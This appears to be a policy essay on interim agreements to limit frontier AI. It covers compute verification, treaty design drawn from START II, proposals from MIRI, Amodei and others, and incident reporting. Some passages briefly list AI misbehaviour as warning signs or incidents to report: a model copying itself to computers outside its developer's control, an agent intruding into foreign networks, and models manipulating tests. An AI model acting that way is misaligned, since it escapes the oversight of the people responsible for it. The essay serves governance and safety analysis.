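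Large data centres are hard to hide. Intelligence agencies probably already know where they are, according to the commentary on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The biggest sites are therefore becoming easier to spot.

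Detection becomes harder as thresholds fall, because inspectors have to find smaller sites and find them faster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites one analysis in which outsiders could detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A site of this size would therefore need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, long enough for someone to notice, but only about eight days to reach 2.8 × 10²⁴, the threshold after a two-year wait.

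Training runs are closer to what a treaty would be meant to limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute thresholds for these runs as a stand-in, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to verify a developer's argument that a model is safe. The hard part is distinguishing training from serving users, ideally without seeing a company's secrets.

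This research has moved quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that software could recognise training in data centres that cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. In October 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* described a power meter that does not touch the chips. In most large training runs, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results in step, which gives their power use a regular rhythm. The meter could detect this rhythm even when an operator hid training inside declared user traffic, and it detected most long runs within a day, despite many attempts to conceal them.

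Other groups are working on different signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) looks for training in the chips' operating data, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into a chip, measured on an Nvidia H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a data centre so inspectors can later check it against what the operator declared.

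All of these methods start from a known site, so none can find a hidden one. *How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen if one caught the other cheating. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if the two governments did not trust the monitoring, they could show each other everything their chips were running, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were off. Switching them off would end the income from serving customers.

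Capability tests measure what people worry about, but their results are hard to turn into a limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied with examples, listed in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), in which loss was a poor guide to capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149.

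A limit on loss alone could push companies to put more effort into later training, which brings its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine several tests and let outside evaluators into its offices. Using several tests would avoid relying on one misleading number, but would make it harder for two governments to agree on whether a model had exceeded the limit. The testing group METR says the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

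Human inspectors could make up for some of these weaknesses. Choussat and Khoja want American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages and records of computer use. They argue that spies can steal most of this information anyway. Even if that is true, a government may tolerate some theft and still refuse to hand everything over.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a less intrusive method, in which each company would publish audited accounts of how it divides its computing power between research on new capabilities and other work. They admit that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. No two rival governments have tried either idea.

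A right to inspect is of little use if no party exercises it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a surprise inspection of another, but that none has ever done so.

### Which lessons of START II transfer?

The legal and political lessons apply unchanged to AI models. A signature has the same limited effect whether the treaty covers missiles or models, and a legislature can still make its consent depend on an outside dispute. A promise that begins only when the treaty enters into force, like the 1997 letters on deactivating missiles, has no effect while the treaty is pending. Fixed deadlines would also cause the same trouble.

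Numerical limits like those on missiles can be applied to AI models only with changes. START I's ceiling of 154 heavy missiles meant the same thing in 2009 as in 1991, but a compute threshold could become much less useful before the treaty containing it took effect.

Inspections and data exchanges would also have to work differently. START I's inspectors visited the other government's military bases, whereas AI inspectors would often enter private companies that have trade secrets, and would need to know about undisclosed models. If an AI treaty lapsed or never entered into force, the nearest equivalent to START I as a fallback would be domestic law, which each government can change without the other's agreement.

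The comparison holds less well for deactivation. Crews would need time to put warheads back on an R-36M, but a company can restart a hosted model within minutes, so a rival would get much less warning.

The physical removal of the R-36M missiles has almost no parallel in AI. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching a crew cut it in two, but watching an engineer delete a model file would not show them whether other copies exist. Age also helped to shrink Russia's force, but it will not remove open-weight models, and a company that retires a hosted model has usually built a better one.

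The original reason for singling out the R-36M does not apply to AI models either. Ten warheads in one silo gave an attacker a reason to strike first, and no AI model concentrates a country's power in one place like that. Hatz describes a proposal in which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals could deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. But those attacks would target infrastructure such as data centres, and copies of the weights could survive elsewhere.

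## How should interim commitments on frontier AI be designed?

People who want limits on frontier AI disagree about whether to start with a treaty, a narrow pact between the United States and China, or a domestic law. Other people oppose any limits, or at least limits that AI companies have helped to write. The choice matters for models that companies release while governments are still deciding.

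### International proposals

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI built with today's methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The limits would last until researchers had learned to build superintelligent AI safely, which could take decades.

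People could keep using existing models. According to the commentary, nobody can prevent the use of weights that developers have already published, so the draft instead limits further training of any older model to 10²³ operations. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, that is 0.1% of the original compute.

The draft has no article on signature, ratification, provisional application or the conditions for entry into force. Its deadlines start at entry into force, when each country would get 120 days to locate and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The cap on further training depends on the same date, because it covers any AI "created before this Agreement entered into force". If ratification took two years, a company would have a reason to hurry, because it could train models far above the limit in that time and then keep using all of them.

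MIRI's appendices describe steps governments could take earlier. The United States and China might set up hotlines, tell each other in advance about very large training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. They would also start locating large chip clusters. All of this would be voluntary, and MIRI calls the full sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

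Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a less demanding pact in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman argues that the United States and China will not soon agree about surveillance or military AI, but neither gains from losing control of its own systems. They should therefore agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the research that AI does on its own, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

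Wagman does not expect perfect verification. The aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better strategy. Several of these warning signs measure change, so the two governments would need a baseline. They could start recording one long before any brake was binding. The brakes apply to development, so they would mainly affect future models.

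Legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Covering deployment is important for the ratification gap because a rule about how companies offer or monitor a model can still apply after the model is finished, when it is too late for a cap on training.

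### Domestic law first

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would start with American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to pace the frontier. The second essay rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. It supports coordination with China but would keep export controls on chips.

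Interim commitments could still cover existing models. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would have developers disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis, so their duties would continue after a model's release.

A domestic law does not need another country's ratification, but it still has to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the mismatch in speed between AI and politics to two hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, a Tolkien character who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

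Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a weaker version of the speed limit on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and it may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A legally required wait would last 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, reports that Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress that month, Parekh notes, which may improve the chances of a law, though President Trump could still veto it.

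Some advocates of an international deal have also moved towards domestic law. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to begin at home and expand from there. They argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate or steal. The researchers call their proposals tentative, and this argument becomes weaker as Chinese developers rely more on their own research.

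### Opposition to limits

The sharpest charge against Amodei's plan is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself and hold back competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks used the phrase for the November plan. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) says Amodei's ideas have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

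Someone can share this suspicion and still want strict rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls an unrestrained race between a handful of companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it.

If every company had to wait the same number of days, the leader would keep its lead, and large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones. The cost of the voluntary waits to Anthropic is unclear, but its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them, so investors apparently were not alarmed. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but the charge of self-interest is a reason to have someone other than the leading company set the thresholds and check compliance, and to exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

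Other opponents prefer self-regulation. In October the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards industry standards but noted that it left questions open. A voluntary commitment can cover existing models immediately and needs no ratification, but a company can drop it just as quickly.

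Delay also harms people, and its opponents can point to a good example in Amodei's September essay. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Anyone who expects AI to speed up medicine has to count even a 60-day wait as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Amodei from the other side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complaining that he asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

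### What to record and freeze at signature

If a treaty sets different rules for existing and new models, governments have to establish which models already exist. On the day they sign, they could exchange lists of the frontier models in use in their countries, including those that companies use only internally. Each entry might give the developer, the date training ended, the approximate training compute, the results of safety tests and whether anyone can download the weights. For an open-weight model, the list could include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the code, so inspectors could tell an original copy from a modified one.

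Early inventories have good historical support. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which MIRI cites in its draft, listed by name the warships that each country had to scrap, and the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's missiles while START I was awaiting ratification. How often to update a list of AI models is a matter of inference. MIRI suggests updating chip registers every 90 days, but the annual reports it proposes for AI systems would miss any model that a company introduced and retired between reports. Adding each model to the list within two weeks of its first use would be safer.

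The list would also set a cut-off date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, but it recognised a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a device before January 1, 1967, so no country could gain that status by testing a bomb during the wait. An AI treaty could do the same by treating a model as "existing" only if its developer had finished training it before signature. Companies could still train large models during the wait, but they would know that the full rules would apply to those models later.

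A standstill, a promise not to add to what the treaty will limit, is harder. Freezing all frontier training would be the most protective version, but it might have to last for years, whereas the SALT I standstill needed to last only four months. MIRI's researchers think even a joint American and Chinese halt would hold for only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

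Governments could more easily freeze acts that nobody can undo, most obviously publishing the weights of a model more capable than any already available for download. A freeze on such releases would specify what a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose means in practice.

This narrower freeze would restrict Chinese companies most, however, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing would probably want something in return, perhaps a waiting period before American companies could use their strongest internal models to build the next ones. Governments could start with a wait as short as Anthropic's and lengthen it as they learned what testers could do in that time. SALT I shows that rivals can accept a freeze from the day of signature, but none of the historical cases shows that they would accept one on open-weight releases.

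A standstill on upgrades also needs an exception for repairs, because companies must be able to fix security holes. The exception could follow MIRI's cap on further training and permit any change that uses less than a set amount of compute. This would still allow some dangerous changes, since even a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards.

### Incident reports from the first day

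Governments can start reporting incidents on the day they sign, because reporting doesn't require them to stop doing anything. The 1988 agreement on missile launches worked this way, and Amodei has welcomed the new incident channel between the United States and China. Governments will find it harder to agree on what counts as an incident.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the following month's breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

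An interim agreement could list the most important events to report, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights, an AI agent's intrusion into a computer network in the other country, and a model copying itself to computers its developer does not control. Governments could also ask companies to report doubtful cases and sort them out afterwards. This list is inference, but the 1988 agreement offers a sound general lesson that both sides need to know exactly what to report and when.

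Reports alone may not be enough. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and wants governments to have the power to investigate serious incidents and see more of how companies use models internally. Those powers would take longer to negotiate, and it would be a pity to delay a simple notification rule until governments agree on them.

### Keeping older rules alive

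START I's limits on the R-36M are firm historical evidence that a fallback regime is valuable. For frontier AI, the fallback would mostly be domestic law, so governments should be careful not to remove old rules before new ones apply.

This is already an issue in the United States. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted state AI rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as strict as the company's own proposal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says any federal override should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint that would write recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states.

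Both approaches could leave a gap if the override took effect before the federal duties did, or if a court later struck those duties down. Congress could prevent this by overriding each state rule only while the matching federal duty is in force. Countries should likewise keep their own testing and reporting laws until a treaty's equivalents are operating, and for some time afterwards.

A fallback that favors one side may not last, as Russia's exit from the conventional forces treaty showed. If the fallback on AI were only American export controls, China would have little reason to respect it.

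### Deadlines and technical annexes

With fixed deadlines like START II's, delay eats into the time for the work, while counting from entry into force rewards late ratification. A compromise would take the later of two dates, with a limit on the total extension:

deadline = min(max(*F*, *E* + *m*), *F* + *c*)

Here *F* is the original fixed date, *E* is the date of entry into force, *m* is the time the work needs, and *c* is the longest extension allowed. Suppose *F* is 24 months after signature, *m* is six months and *c* is 12 months. If the treaty enters into force after 27 months, the deadline is month 33. If it enters into force after 40 months, the extension has already run out at month 36, so the duty applies from the day the treaty enters into force.

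START II supports the need for a rule of this kind, although the formula is untested. Deadlines should also be easier to handle for AI. Destroying missiles takes years, whereas testing or registering a model takes weeks or months, so a treaty could count the deadlines for those duties from entry into force and still keep them short. The cut-off date for existing models, however, should stay fixed at signature, because moving it would encourage a race.

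A deadline should also allow enough time for the work it requires. Article V of the MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to register every covered chip cluster. An appendix, however, gives an expected timeline in which countries register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest only after two years.

Fixed compute thresholds present another timing problem because they cover fewer dangerous models every year. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would not need ratification, but it would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. MIRI notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments.

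Legislatures may dislike letting a technical body change the threshold. The US Senate asked to vote on any change to START II's timetable, and it would probably guard an AI threshold as closely. A treaty could set bounds in advance, letting the technical body lower a compute threshold by up to, say, a factor of ten a year and sending larger changes back to the legislatures. That would keep up with annual progress of threefold, which the MIRI draft uses, or sixfold, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates more recently. START II's history supports having a quick procedure, since the treaty's extension needed a new vote that it never got.

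### Linked disputes and expiry dates

Disputes over other issues kept both START II and the adapted conventional forces treaty from entering into force. START II's preamble mentioned the ABM Treaty. Negotiators cannot stop a legislature from adding conditions, but they would do better to leave other disputes out of an AI treaty's text, so that it doesn't encourage such conditions. The treaty could also provide that interim duties continue if another agreement fails, unless a government gives separate notice to end them.

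Chips will be the hardest subject to keep separate from safety. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls, but China wants better access to advanced chips. Chips are also the easiest thing for inspectors to count, so almost any serious verification plan will involve them. It may be better to negotiate on chips openly, in a parallel agreement with its own timetable, than to pretend the two subjects are unrelated.

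Interim duties need an end date, or governments may never replace them. The MIRI draft would be permanent, with a review conference every three years, which is reasonable for a final treaty but not for a temporary one. An 18-month term would let governments correct early mistakes, although it would also make a lapse like START I's more likely.

Different duties could therefore expire in different ways. Incident reporting and the exchange of model lists could renew automatically unless a government objected, because they are a light burden and are most useful without interruptions. A standstill could end unless both governments, and if necessary their legislatures, approved an extension. The 14-month gap between START I and New START supports automatic renewal for reporting and exchanges, but letting a standstill end by default rests on a judgement about what legislatures would tolerate.

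### Three models under four designs

To see how the choices work together, suppose that countries A and B sign a treaty on frontier AI. Outside testers must examine all frontier models already in use within six months, and all new ones before release. Developers must report serious incidents within three days and may not publish the weights of a new model that fails its tests.

A ratifies after 12 months. B ratifies after 30, but adds the condition that it will not exchange instruments of ratification until A ratifies a separate agreement on chip exports. At month 36, A abandons the chip agreement, and B announces that it will not join the treaty.

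Suppose a company in A already offers a hosted model at signature and retires it at month 14. A company in B releases a second hosted model at month 8 and retires it at month 26. A developer in B published a third, open-weight model shortly before the signing, and people keep using copies of it throughout.

| Design | Existing hosted model | Model released at month 8 | Open-weight model | After the collapse at month 36 |
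|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties only on entry into force | No treaty test or reports | No treaty test or reports | No treaty test or reports | Nothing to end |
| Political commitment from signature | Tested if its developer cooperates | Tested if its developer cooperates | Tested easily, since anyone can download it | Either government can stop the same day |
| Provisional application from signature, with six months' notice | Tested by month 6 | Tested before release | Tested by month 6; copies remain | Duties end at month 42 |
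| Matching domestic laws, from month 9 in A and month 15 in B | Incidents reported from month 9; retired before its test is due at month 15 | Released untested, then tested by month 21 | Tested by month 21; copies remain | Both laws continue until repealed |

The treaty could not have entered into force before month 30. Both hosted models were gone by then, so it would have come too late for them even if the exchange of ratifications had gone smoothly. The first design was therefore failing before the collapse at month 36.

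Provisional application covers the hosted models best, but it depends on both governments having the legal power to order tests on the day they sign, and they might have to pass laws first. Domestic laws start later but last longest. An obvious approach is to combine a political commitment at signature with matching laws that each legislature passes later. If B never passed its law, A would have to decide whether to keep its own companies under rules that did not apply to B's.

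The outcome for the open-weight model hardly changes from row to row, because no design can recover the copies already released. Testing the model would still help hospitals, banks and software companies learn what they might need to defend against. The treaty's ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous new model would do more, but only if it applied before the developer published them.

### Objections and replies

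If governments can get most of what they want from interim duties, they may never bother to ratify. GATT, which applied provisionally for 47 years, is good evidence of this risk. But withholding interim duties does not guarantee ratification. START II had almost none and never entered into force, although START I's limits may have made the delay easier to accept.

A better response is to reserve some benefits for countries that ratify. The MIRI draft, for instance, would generally deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement. An interim version could allow chip sales for a limited time and make permanent access depend on ratification. That might persuade a country that needed to import chips, but it would give the United States little reason to ratify.

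A second worry is that a standstill would freeze the lead of whichever company or country is in front, because nobody could train a stronger model. A government that is behind will see the agreement much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. But an upper limit set at the leader's current level can have the opposite effect, because others can keep improving until they reach it. MIRI's researchers admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

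So each government may fear losing from the same standstill, for opposite reasons. SALT I is somewhat reassuring, since both governments accepted unequal numbers of launchers because each had other strengths. Still, this objection is a good reason to start with inventories and incident reports, which don't change any government's position.

Critics can also say that nobody could verify an interim agreement in time. This is a serious problem for secret training runs and undeclared internal models, but less so for commitments that outsiders can check without special access. Anyone can see whether a developer has published new weights, and testers can examine a hosted model through the service its customers use. Incident reporting can be partly checked, because the victims of an intrusion may reveal it even when the developer does not.

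Wagman's standard, that cheating should be detectable and its consequences serious enough to deter it, seems reasonable for a temporary deal. A government risks less by trusting a rival for 18 months than by trusting it indefinitely, although 18 months can be a long time in AI. The 1991 reductions went ahead with no agreed checks, and doubts about them grew later. An interim agreement could move as quickly if it also set a date by which better verification must start.

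Finally, either side can usually end an interim commitment by giving notice, perhaps when it matters most. A notice period helps, but it has to suit the technology. MIRI proposes 12 months and would require a departing country to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. No major power is likely to accept that in a temporary deal. Six months is more plausible, and would give the other side time to strengthen its defences and decide whether to continue alone.

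Some of what an interim agreement achieves also lasts after it ends. Each side kept what it had learned from the missile inspections of 1991 and 1992 after the exhibitions finished. Similarly, governments would keep their lists of models, their test results and the phone numbers of the people who handled the last incident. Domestic laws would stay in force until they were repealed, which takes longer than sending notice to end an agreement and usually has to happen in public.
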